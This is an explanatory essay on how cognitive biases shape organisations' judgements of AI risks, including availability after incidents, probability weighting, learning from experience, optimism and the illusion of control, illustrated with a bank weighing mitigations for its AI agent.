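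Some people know the arguments well and remain unconcerned. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects gradual development that leaves time for countermeasures, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both can readily think of examples. Podcast guests are an unusual group, though, and a manager who has never considered the question could still be unconcerned because no examples come to mind.

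### What headlines and incidents change

Vivid AI stories could also distort priorities by drawing attention away from other problems. Critics of the focus on human extinction often argue that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

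Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

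These are some of the best experiments on how people judge AI risks, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. They show that a few headlines can make the risk they describe seem more dangerous, as availability predicts, although readers may also have learned something from them. The results are less informative about distraction inside a company, because participants rated each risk separately and could worry about all of them at once. A risk committee that can fund only two of three projects has to drop one, so a vivid story could displace a duller risk even if nobody on the committee had come to think the duller risk less serious. Testing this would require an experiment that gives people a fixed budget.

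IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports on a survey, commissioned by the company, of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. In the survey, 80% said that an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. The survey defined incidents broadly, including agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches. Of the organisations with such an incident, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

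IBM sells AI systems and advice on governing them, so it benefits if executives believe their governance is falling behind. Nordqvist (2026) adds in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that the survey relies on executives' own reports from organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and that an unchanged policy doesn't mean nobody acted. The organisation may have fixed the software or retrained its staff.

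Even taken at face value, the 40% is hard to interpret. A high figure could mean that leaders learn from incidents or overreact to them, and a low one could mean that they ignore incidents or that most incidents were minor. The published findings also omit how many organisations without an incident changed their policies in the same year. Many probably did, because 41% of the executives in the EU said they were speeding up investment in governance ahead of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027. Legal requirements may be influencing priorities here at least as much as remembered incidents. The share of executives with a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance, only 37%, is more telling, because a board without some such estimate has little to compare the latest incident with.

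### When reacting to an incident is reasonable

Reacting to recent incidents can be entirely rational. An incident is evidence, and for a technology as new as AI agents, it may be a large share of the available evidence. Tversky and Kahneman called availability a valid clue to frequency. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention field surveys in which people judged natural hazards more accurately when one had struck recently. The insurance pattern also has a partly rational explanation. Gallagher found that it best fitted a model in which people draw correct conclusions from the floods they know about, but have forgotten older ones or never heard of them.

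News of a leak at another bank can bias the committee's estimate of risk B, a leak of customer data, if the committee ignores the banks that had no leak. The bank puts the yearly probability at 0.1, and the mitigation pays only if the probability is above 0.08. Suppose the estimate rests on evidence equivalent to two leaks in 20 years of operation, and then a leak at another bank makes the news. If the committee adds one leak and one year to its record, it gets three leaks in 21 years, or about 0.14, and the case for the mitigation looks stronger. But if 50 banks ran similar agents that year and only one had a leak, the full record is three leaks in 70 years of operation, or about 0.04. The estimate should therefore fall, and the mitigation no longer pays.

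The error in this example is to count the leak and ignore the 49 banks with no reported leak. Tversky and Kahneman described the same mistake in a clinician who remembers the depressed patients who attempted suicide and forgets the many who did not. Banks without AI leaks are hard to count, because banks don't announce every leak. If three of the other 49 had unreported leaks, the estimate would return to 0.086 and the mitigation would again be worth buying. A committee that treats the news as a sign of several hidden leaks may be right, but it should say how many it is assuming.

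The cause of an incident can matter more than its frequency. If the other bank's leak came from a flaw in a model that both banks use, that single case is enough to justify urgent action, because the bank's own agent probably has the same flaw. A committee therefore has better reason to react if it has looked into the cause than if it has only read the headline.

If a risk's priority has fallen a year after an incident, although the system, its safeguards and its use are unchanged, the reason is probably that people have forgotten the incident. But if the company has since replaced the model, the incident may be less relevant. AI systems change quickly enough to justify some decline in priority, so forgetting is harder to identify with AI risks than with floods.

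The clearest test of whether vivid presentation raises concern would hold the facts constant. A company could give half of its risk managers an incident as a news story with a named victim, and the other half the same facts as an incident log entry. If the first group rated the risk higher, the extra concern would come from the presentation.

Even learning well from incidents would do little about risks that have not yet caused any. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing flood plains treated the largest recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. A bank that revised its risk register only after incidents would make the same mistake with its AI agent. It could update the register perfectly after every wrong answer and leak, and still rank runaway payments last until the first $200m loss.

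## Why small probabilities are sometimes exaggerated and sometimes ignored

The bank could also make the opposite mistake and worry far too much about risk C, the runaway series of wrong payments. People insure themselves against unlikely losses and buy lottery tickets with almost no chance of winning, so they seem to give rare events more weight than the odds justify. Yet many people who live on flood plains do not insure their homes. Psychologists have good evidence for both patterns, and part of the explanation is how people learn about a risk. People tend to give a failure too much weight when they read that it has a 0.5% chance, and too little when they know the system only from using it, because they have probably never seen that failure. Fear and a habit of treating very small chances as zero also affect how much weight people give to rare events.

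### When people read the odds

Prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed in the 1970s to describe how people choose between gambles, replaces each probability with a decision weight. The weight measures how much an outcome influences the choice. It is not a belief, since a person can know that the chance is 0.005 and still choose as if it were higher. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for the weight w of a probability p:

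w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get more weight and large ones less. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.69. For C, 0.005^0.69 is about 0.0258 and 0.995^0.69 is about 0.9965. Their sum, 1.0224, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0326. Dividing 0.0258 by 1.0326 gives C a weight of about 0.025, five times its probability.

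| Risk | Yearly probability | Decision weight | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong answers to customers | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| B: a leak of customer data | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| C: a runaway series of wrong payments | 0.005 | 0.025 | 5.0 |

The theory also assumes that each extra dollar of loss hurts slightly less than the one before, which partly offsets this. With both effects included, a board that chose like the typical participant would pay up to about $1m for the mitigation that halves C's probability, although it saves only $0.5m in expected loss. The board would still correctly rank C first, but might overspend on it.

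The estimates came from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three sessions. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, although the expected loss was $4. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the equivalent sure loss was only $3, against an expected loss of $2. The students received a flat fee, so they did not bear these losses.

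No probability in the experiment was lower than 0.01, and the formula fitted well only between 0.05 and 0.95. The weight of 0.025 for C is therefore an extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them entirely.

### When people learn from experience

People who work with an AI system learn about its risks mostly by using it, and rarely read its odds of failure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) compared these two ways of learning among 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half of them read descriptions of gambles. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

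In the problem most like C, the options were a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who used the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Each difference was in the direction one would expect if the students who learned from experience gave the rare outcome too little weight.

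The students made a median of 15 draws per problem, counting both buttons, and a short series of draws is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that this was a matter of statistics rather than psychology. When they applied prospect theory to the frequencies each student had seen, it predicted most of the choices. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the probabilities closely followed the frequencies they had observed, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this account, the students judged their evidence fairly well, but the evidence was misleading.

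A later meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), mostly supports Fox and Hadar. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, much less than in the original study, but was about 20 points when one of the options was safe. In 36% of trials, participants never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. This was the largest cause of the gap, but some gap remained even when people had seen each outcome about as often as its probability implied. Klingebiel and Zhu explain part of the gap more charitably. A few draws justify less confidence than a stated probability, and people in their two laboratory studies took this into account.

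The bank's decision about C resembles the problems with the larger gap, because the bank has to choose between a certain cost and a small chance of a large loss. Suppose each of many teams has 20 independent system-years of experience, perhaps from running 20 agents for a year. The chance that a team has seen no runaway payments is 0.995^20, or about 90%, so about nine teams in ten would observe a failure rate of zero. The rest would have seen at least one failure and would observe a rate of 0.05 or more, at least ten times the true rate of 0.005. The average across all the teams would still be about right.

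Telling a team the odds may help only for a while. When experimenters state the odds and then let people make the same choice repeatedly with feedback, people tend to avoid the rare loss at first but later risk it.

### Fear and the size of the harm

Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for cases where people react to how bad an outcome would be but give little weight to how likely it is. In 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1%, and $10 if it was 99%. For avoiding a $20 loss at the same probabilities, the median answers were $1 and $18. The students almost ignored probability when they imagined pain, although they took account of it when they stood to lose money.

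Sunstein found something similar when he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the median offer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for one in 100,000. With a graphic description of the cancer, the median was $100 for both risks. These were small studies with hypothetical payments, so the exact amounts matter less than the pattern.

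Probability neglect would not always make a board spend more. If a board dreads C equally at probabilities of 0.005 and 0.0025, a mitigation that halves the probability will seem to achieve nothing. The board might reject it and demand a much more expensive one that removes the risk completely.

People can also be insensitive to the size of a harm. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the measure would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman proposed that people in all three groups pictured one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that this image determined their offers.

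The study has many critics. The survey also gave the birds as a share of the total population, and the three shares ranged only from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so the measures may have seemed similarly minor to respondents. Exxon, then facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research and stood to gain if courts distrusted such surveys. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar studies and found that people in most of them offered more for larger benefits. The bird study is therefore weak evidence that a board would react in much the same way to a leak of 100,000 customer records and a leak of a million, though a board may well do so.

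Experiments on dividing a budget come closer to what a risk committee does. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide $100m among three independent threats to human survival. Humanity had to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival was the product of the three chances. This makes work on the most likely catastrophe especially valuable. For example, if the chances of surviving two threats are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%.

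Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the likelier catastrophes. According to a model fitted to their answers, they responded to the chance of survival only about a quarter as strongly as they should have. The total sample was large (2,072 people), but the probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. For threats as rare as C, this particular mistake would do very little harm, because if the chance of surviving every threat is above 99%, those chances are nearly equal. The money should then go to whichever threat it reduces most per dollar.

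### Treating a small chance as zero

In 1977, Slovic and colleagues let people buy insurance in a laboratory game at a price equal to the expected loss. People insured against likely small losses more often than unlikely large ones, the opposite of what decision weights predict. Slovic's group suggested that people stop worrying about a risk once its probability falls below some threshold. Howard Kunreuther, an economist who worked with Slovic, surveyed homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes and found that many had no insurance, even where the government subsidised it.

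Later experiments gave mixed results. In 1993, Gary McClelland and colleagues found that some people would pay nothing to insure against a rare loss, while others offered several times the expected loss. In 2009, Susan Laury and colleagues used larger losses of real money and found that people bought more insurance against the rarer losses. The review by Botzen and colleagues describes similarly mixed findings on floods. A Swiss study found that people overweighted the small probability of an extreme flood. In an experiment with Dutch homeowners, who rarely experience floods, people generally underweighted very low probabilities, and the results were consistent with people ignoring probabilities below some threshold.

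A threshold also makes priorities depend on how a company divides up its risks. Suppose the bank ignores anything with a yearly probability below 1%, and its register lists ten independent ways for an agent to lose a large sum, each with a yearly probability of 0.5%. All ten fall below the threshold, but the chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 4.9%. The same risk would be well above the threshold if the register listed it as a single entry, "large loss caused by an agent".

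### What this means for a board and a team

The table applies each idea to a board that has just read a report on C, and to a team that runs the agent but has never seen it fail this way.

| Idea | Board that has read the report | Team that has never seen the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision weights | Gives C up to about five times its proper weight | Overweights C only if told the odds |
| Learning from experience | Little effect while the report is the main source | Treats C as nearly impossible |
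| Probability neglect | Reacts to the harm and hardly notices whether the chance is 0.005 or 0.0005 | Little reaction until someone describes the harm vividly |
| Threshold | Ignores C if 0.005 seems too small to matter | Ignores C because the observed rate is zero |
| Insensitivity to scale | Reacts similarly to losses of $200m and $2bn | The same, once told the size of the loss |

The ideas lead to mostly the same predictions about the team but different ones about the board. Decision weights predict that the board will overspend on C, while a threshold predicts that it will spend nothing. Anyone who picks the idea after seeing the decision can therefore explain whatever the board did as a bias, so a prediction counts as evidence only if it is made before the decision.

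The clearest prediction is that the board will rate C higher than the team does. Even this would be hard to test by comparing the two groups, because the team also knows more about the system and may have reasons to play down its faults. A company could instead randomly assign half of a group of engineers to see the stated odds and the other half to explore a simulated log with the same failure rate.

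Studies of AI errors from 2025 and 2026 do not fill this gap, because most of the errors in them are common. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used a diagram-making AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a simulated medical system that was wrong about one recurring type of case. Neither design can show how people treat a failure that most of them will never see.

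Other studies do suggest that a visible mistake matters a great deal. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated an AI system that looks for people near railway tracks. Its average rating was 95 when it found everyone, but only about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, several participants recalled checking later tasks more carefully after seeing or hearing about a failure. This fits the research on experience, since people who have not seen a failure lack that prompt to check. However, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that even serious errors did not much change how people used AI if they felt it let them do more. They seemed to think this benefit outweighed the errors.

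Surveys about catastrophic AI risk give little support to probability neglect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. If people responded mainly to how terrible an outcome would be, warnings of extinction should have moved them most. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. They may have ignored how small the risk was, or sensibly judged how bad a catastrophe would be. To distinguish these explanations, the survey would have to show whether people answer differently at 0.01%. The idea that organisations misjudge rare AI failures in the ways described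 here is therefore an inference from evidence about gambles, insurance and floods.

### When it is reasonable to set a tiny probability aside

Every organisation has to ignore some possibilities, because even discussing them takes time. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $200m has an expected loss of $200, which is less than a meeting to discuss it would cost. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that this was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and that healthy men of that age did not worry about it.

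Such a cut-off also protects against a weakness of expected loss. If no probability is too small to count, anyone can move a risk to the top of the register by imagining a large enough disaster. But a fixed cut-off ignores the size of the loss and the cost of preventing it. The $0.2m mitigation for C pays for itself if the probability is above 0.002. If the possible loss were $2bn, it would pay for itself at any probability above 0.0002. The bank could reasonably dismiss a probability of 0.001 in the first case but not in the second.

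All this assumes that someone has good reason to think the probability is small. For many AI risks, nobody has a well-supported figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, ranging from less than 0.01%, in a scenario linked to LeCun, to about 10% by 2100, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Estimates also differ widely between groups. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer from people attending a Harvard event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that when people at AI labs say 10%, they may only mean that they are very uncertain.

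This disagreement does not justify ignoring the numbers, because uncertainty about a probability does not make it low. Suppose the bank's analyst thinks C's probability is either 0.0001 or 0.01, and cannot say which is more likely. The average is about 0.005, which is high enough to justify the mitigation. The bank can dismiss C only if it has grounds for ruling out the higher figure, and a feeling that such numbers are speculative is not sufficient grounds.

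Small estimates can also come from multiplying guesses. An analyst might put the chance that the agent misreads a large instruction this year at 0.5, the chance that someone has left the payment limit too high at 0.1, and the chance that nobody stops the payments in time at 0.1. The product is 0.005. But if the limit is too high because the payments team is overworked, the same team will probably be slow to notice the wrong payments. Raising the last figure to 0.5 to account for this gives 0.025. This happens to be the weight that prospect theory predicts for C, so a board that seemed to be exaggerating the risk could be right.

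A new AI system has no track record to show whether it is safe, but older systems may offer a useful comparison. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400m in under an hour. A bank that looks only for cases of runaway payments by AI agents may find none, but if it looks for automated systems that lost large sums before anyone could stop them, it will find at least the Knight Capital case.

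## How optimism and a sense of control lower risk estimates

Knowing how often other organisations fail helps only if managers think the figure applies to their own. Suppose the manager in charge of the bank's agent accepts that similar banks have a 0.1 chance each year of risk B, a leak of customer data, but puts this bank's chance at 0.05 because "our controls are better". The $0.2m mitigation then seems to save $0.125m instead of $0.25m, so the manager declines it. Any estimate below 0.08 would lead to the same decision. The decision on risk C, the runaway payments, is less sensitive to optimism. If the manager halved its probability from 0.005 to 0.0025, the mitigation would still save $0.25m and be worth buying.

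The manager may be right, since some banks do have better controls than others. But psychologists have described several ways in which people in this position go wrong, and it is easy to confuse them:

- Comparative optimism is thinking that something bad is less likely to happen to oneself, or one's own organisation, than to others like it. It is the most studied form of optimism bias.
- The planning fallacy is expecting one's own project to finish on time while knowing that most similar projects finish late.
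- Overprecision is being too sure that an estimate is accurate, and so giving too narrow a range.
- The illusion of control is overestimating one's influence over events that depend partly or wholly on chance.

### Thinking one's own organisation is safer

In Neil Weinstein's classic study of comparative optimism, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances as higher for good events and lower for bad ones. In a second study, students listed what affected their own chances. Other students who read these lists became less optimistic about themselves, probably because they realised their classmates had advantages too. A similar problem affects the bank's manager, who knows this bank's controls in detail but has probably never seen a competitor's.

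A later study by Weinstein has also been replicated. According to FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a database of replications, a 2020 repeat found an effect in the same direction, though at 0.4 standard deviations it was weaker than the original.

Not everyone accepts that these results show a bias. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a paper that reuses Weinstein's title, demonstrated that people with no bias at all could produce the same pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future and answers on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get the disease choose +3. The other 94% have no risk, which is a little below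 the average of 6%, so they might choose −1. The mean answer is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would mistake these accurate answers for optimism. To balance the other answers, the people who will get cancer would have to answer about +16, which the scale does not allow. The same could happen with data leaks. If a tenth of banks have careless controls and cause nearly all the leaks, the other nine tenths are right to call themselves safer than average.

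Rare good events help separate the two explanations. Wishful thinkers should overestimate their chances of experiencing these events, but the artefact makes people look pessimistic about them, since most people will not experience any given rare event. Harris and colleagues asked 102 students at Cardiff University about 40 events on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was −0.32 for bad events, which looks like optimism, but −0.46 for good events, many of them rare, which looks like pessimism. Perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation between events, and perceived desirability made no independent contribution. In five studies, Harris and colleagues found no optimism once they had controlled for the artefacts.

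An honest mistake could also produce much the same results. *Egocentrism and focalism* proposes that people focus on their own chances and give too little thought to everyone else's. They therefore believe they are less likely than others to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones. On this account, the manager would think the bank less likely than its competitors to suffer a leak or a runaway payment, but more likely to give customers wrong answers.

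Weinstein and three colleagues argued in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) that the artefact objection mainly affects one of four types of unrealistic optimism, the type measured by averaging how members of a group compare their own risk with other people's. Even there, they argued, the problem is smaller than it seems. Comparing predictions with outcomes avoids the problem. If managers at 50 banks each put their yearly chance of a leak at 0.05, their estimates imply an average of 2.5 leaks a year. About five leaks a year over several years would show that the managers as a group were too optimistic. A single year with five leaks would not, because five or more would occur in about one year in ten even if the estimates were right.

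Another solution is to ask about the median, since at most half of a group can be above it. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known study of this kind with 1,203 people, most of whom rated their driving as safer and more skilful than the typical driver's. Some of them may just have had different ideas of good driving. However, *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman) confirmed with 756 people that we tend to rate ourselves above average at easy skills and below average at difficult ones. A company that finds AI safety difficult might therefore underrate itself.

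None of these studies asked managers about AI. IBM's survey of executives, described earlier, covered incidents and governance in their own organisations, so it cannot show whether those executives think their organisations are safer than others. A better survey would ask managers whether their firm is in the safer half of its industry for a specific risk, such as data leaks, and then count the leaks at each firm.

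### Late projects and narrow ranges

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the 37 met their own prediction, and fewer than half met even the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as it could. Still, students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77).

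In later studies, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions. The students mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned earlier projects. When they explained past delays, they tended to blame outside causes that would not recur. The optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the new prediction. A remedy called reference class forecasting builds on this idea. People predicting when someone else would finish were too pessimistic.

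A late safeguard leaves an organisation unprotected for longer. Suppose the bank expects to install the mitigation for C in six months, but the work overruns in the same proportion as the theses and takes almost ten. During the extra four months, the yearly probability of a runaway payment is 0.005 instead of 0.0025, which adds about $0.17m to the expected loss, almost as much as the mitigation costs. Buehler and colleagues note that a project's backers may also give optimistic dates deliberately to win approval, but the thesis students had little reason to do that in a telephone survey.

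The best evidence about overprecision comes from executives. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed quarterly forecasts of the return on the S&P 500 share index, made from 2001 to 2011, mostly by chief financial officers of American companies. Each forecaster gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The return should have been within these ranges 80% of the time, but across more than 13,300 forecasts it was within them only 36% of the time.

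This percentage depends heavily on a few bad years, because all the executives were forecasting the same market and a single crash would make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. The width of the ranges is more convincing evidence, since they averaged 14.5 percentage points, while a range covering the middle 80% of past yearly returns would have been 42.2 points wide. Only 5% to 8% of invited executives responded to each survey, so the sample may not be typical.

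People can be overprecise without being optimistic. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the same survey in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and found that the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, but the executives' ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time. After a miss, they widened their next range by only about two percentage points, and they widened it less if they had missed more often before.

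This kind of overconfidence can lead the bank to neglect C even if its analyst is right about the most likely probability, because the right decision depends on the average of the plausible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. If the best guess is 0.001 but there is a one-in-five chance that the probability is really 0.01, the average is 0.0028, which is high enough to justify the mitigation.

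### Feeling in control

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the illusion of control in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Some chose their ticket, and the experimenter gave the others theirs. Langer then asked how much they would sell it back for. The 27 people who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the other 26 wanted $1.96. Langer took this as a sign that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win.

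Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the people who chose their tickets may have picked a player they liked, or feared they would regret selling a ticket that later won. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, they found that choice rarely made anyone more confident of a good outcome. In the first experiment, people who chose their lottery numbers rated their chances of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who received random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. When a difference did appear, it was because some participants already believed that one option was luckier and chose it. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts four earlier failed replications, which Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995.

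Clark and Wohl reply that choice was only one of several influences Langer studied, and some of the others look more solid. In a companion study, Langer and a colleague found that people who won early in a game of pure chance thought they were better at predicting the results. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance* reports that an online replication found the same effect, but smaller. Frequent success also helps to create the illusion of control. In the experiments reported in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people felt more in control of a light bulb if it lit up more often, and those who felt more in control kept trying longer when the rewards shrank.

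These results resemble a team's experience of running an AI agent more closely than Langer's lottery does. A team that has seen its agent complete hundreds of tasks may credit its own instructions and checks, even if most of the tasks were easy. A sense of control may also encourage optimism. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a survey of more than 8,600 people, respondents were more optimistic about avoiding COVID-19, which they thought they could largely control, than about how ill it would make them. However, the difference in perceived control explained only a small part of the difference in optimism.

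The bank's staff also have some real control over the agent, such as through payment limits. If they overestimate that control, their mistake would be more like that of stock traders and sports bettors, who have some skill but overestimate it. Staff can partly check how much control they have by trying to make a test copy of the agent exceed its limits.

### Wanting the estimate to be low

All four errors can occur without a motive. A manager who knows too little about other banks' controls would underestimate the risk even with nothing to gain from a low figure. In motivated reasoning, by contrast, someone who wants a particular conclusion scrutinises evidence for it less closely than evidence against it, usually without noticing. A manager who hopes to launch the agent soon may accept a favourable audit at once but look for flaws in an unfavourable one. Motivated reasoning also differs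 from knowingly entering a figure that is too low.

One sign of motivated reasoning is that people respond more to good news than to bad. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes experiments in which people estimate their chance of suffering something like a robbery, learn how common it is, and then estimate again. They change their estimates more when the event turns out to be less common than they had thought. Shah and colleagues argued that unbiased people could produce this pattern, and reported the opposite pattern for pleasant events. Garrett and Sharot traced that reversal to Shah and colleagues' use of mostly rare events, which leave more room to revise an estimate down than up. When they used events with frequencies centred on 50%, they found a stronger response to good news for both pleasant and unpleasant events. This is reasonable evidence that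 wishes affect beliefs, but the experiments studied people judging their own lives, not risk committees.

Even moderate favouritism of this kind could change the bank's decision. Suppose the manager's initial estimate for B is 0.1, and two equally good audits then estimate the risk at 0.05 and 0.15. The manager moves four fifths of the way towards the good news and one fifth of the way towards the bad. If the good news comes first, the estimate falls to 0.06 and then rises to 0.078. If the bad news comes first, it rises to 0.11 and then falls to 0.062. In both cases it ends below 0.08 and the bank declines the mitigation, although the audits average 0.1.

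A company could test this by giving the same risk file to managers whose bonuses depend on a launch and to managers with no stake in it. If only the first group gave low estimates, ignorance of other firms' controls could not explain the difference. Collecting the estimates anonymously would help rule out deliberate understatement.

### Whether developers misjudge their own systems

In a 2018 draft, the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied several of these ideas to developers of an AI system too powerful for people to stop once it was running. He argued that without an established science for assessing such systems, developers would fall back on intuition, which would make their system seem safer than it was. The illusion of control would lead them to overlook the danger of losing control. Optimism bias would lead them to think their system safer than other developers' systems, or at least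 unlikely to kill its own developers. The mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often, would make them more comfortable with the system as they worked on it. Sunk costs would then discourage them from switching to a safer design.

The premise about intuition is now only partly true. Large developers run safety tests and describe them in model cards, but someone still has to judge whether a good result means a system will be safe in use.

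The illusion of control is probably the weakest of the biases in the argument. Critch chose biases that he believed had survived psychology's replication problems, and for this one he cited a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments. Klusowski and colleagues have since undermined its best-known example, which involves lottery players. The comparison is also weak because lottery players have no control at all, while developers can retrain, restrict or switch off a model. The argument needs evidence that people overestimate control they partly have, and the research on early and frequent success is a better starting point for that.

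One of the two claims in Critch's point about optimism is that developers would not expect their system to kill them. Comparative optimism gives little support for this claim, because human extinction would affect developers and everyone else alike. In two of their studies, Harris and colleagues even found that people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

The other claim, that developers think their own systems are safer than their competitors', is more plausible. Anthropic described its share sale as a step towards reducing AI's dangers, which we would expect from a developer with comparative optimism, but also from one that really was safer. As in the lung cancer example, if one of five developers is reckless, the other four can all be safer than average. But if four of the five said they were in the safer half of the industry, at least one would have to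 be wrong.

The mere exposure effect has strong laboratory support, including a review of 208 experiments. Those experiments measured liking, so the argument also depends on people judging the things they like as safer, which the affect heuristic, described earlier, gives some support for. But developers see more of their system's failures than anyone else does, and this could make them more wary of it.

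Researchers could test much of the argument by showing the same safety results to staff at several AI companies, telling half that the results came from their own company and half that they came from a competitor. If staff rated the results as safer when they believed their own company had produced them, that would be direct evidence of bias.

### The cost of too much pessimism

Critch recognised that people can also overestimate the risks of a technology and lose its benefits. He did not think this was holding back AI development in 2018, since researchers were well funded and mostly optimistic, but it may hold back companies deciding whether to use AI. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* notes that overestimating a risk has opportunity costs, because people give up likely gains to avoid it.

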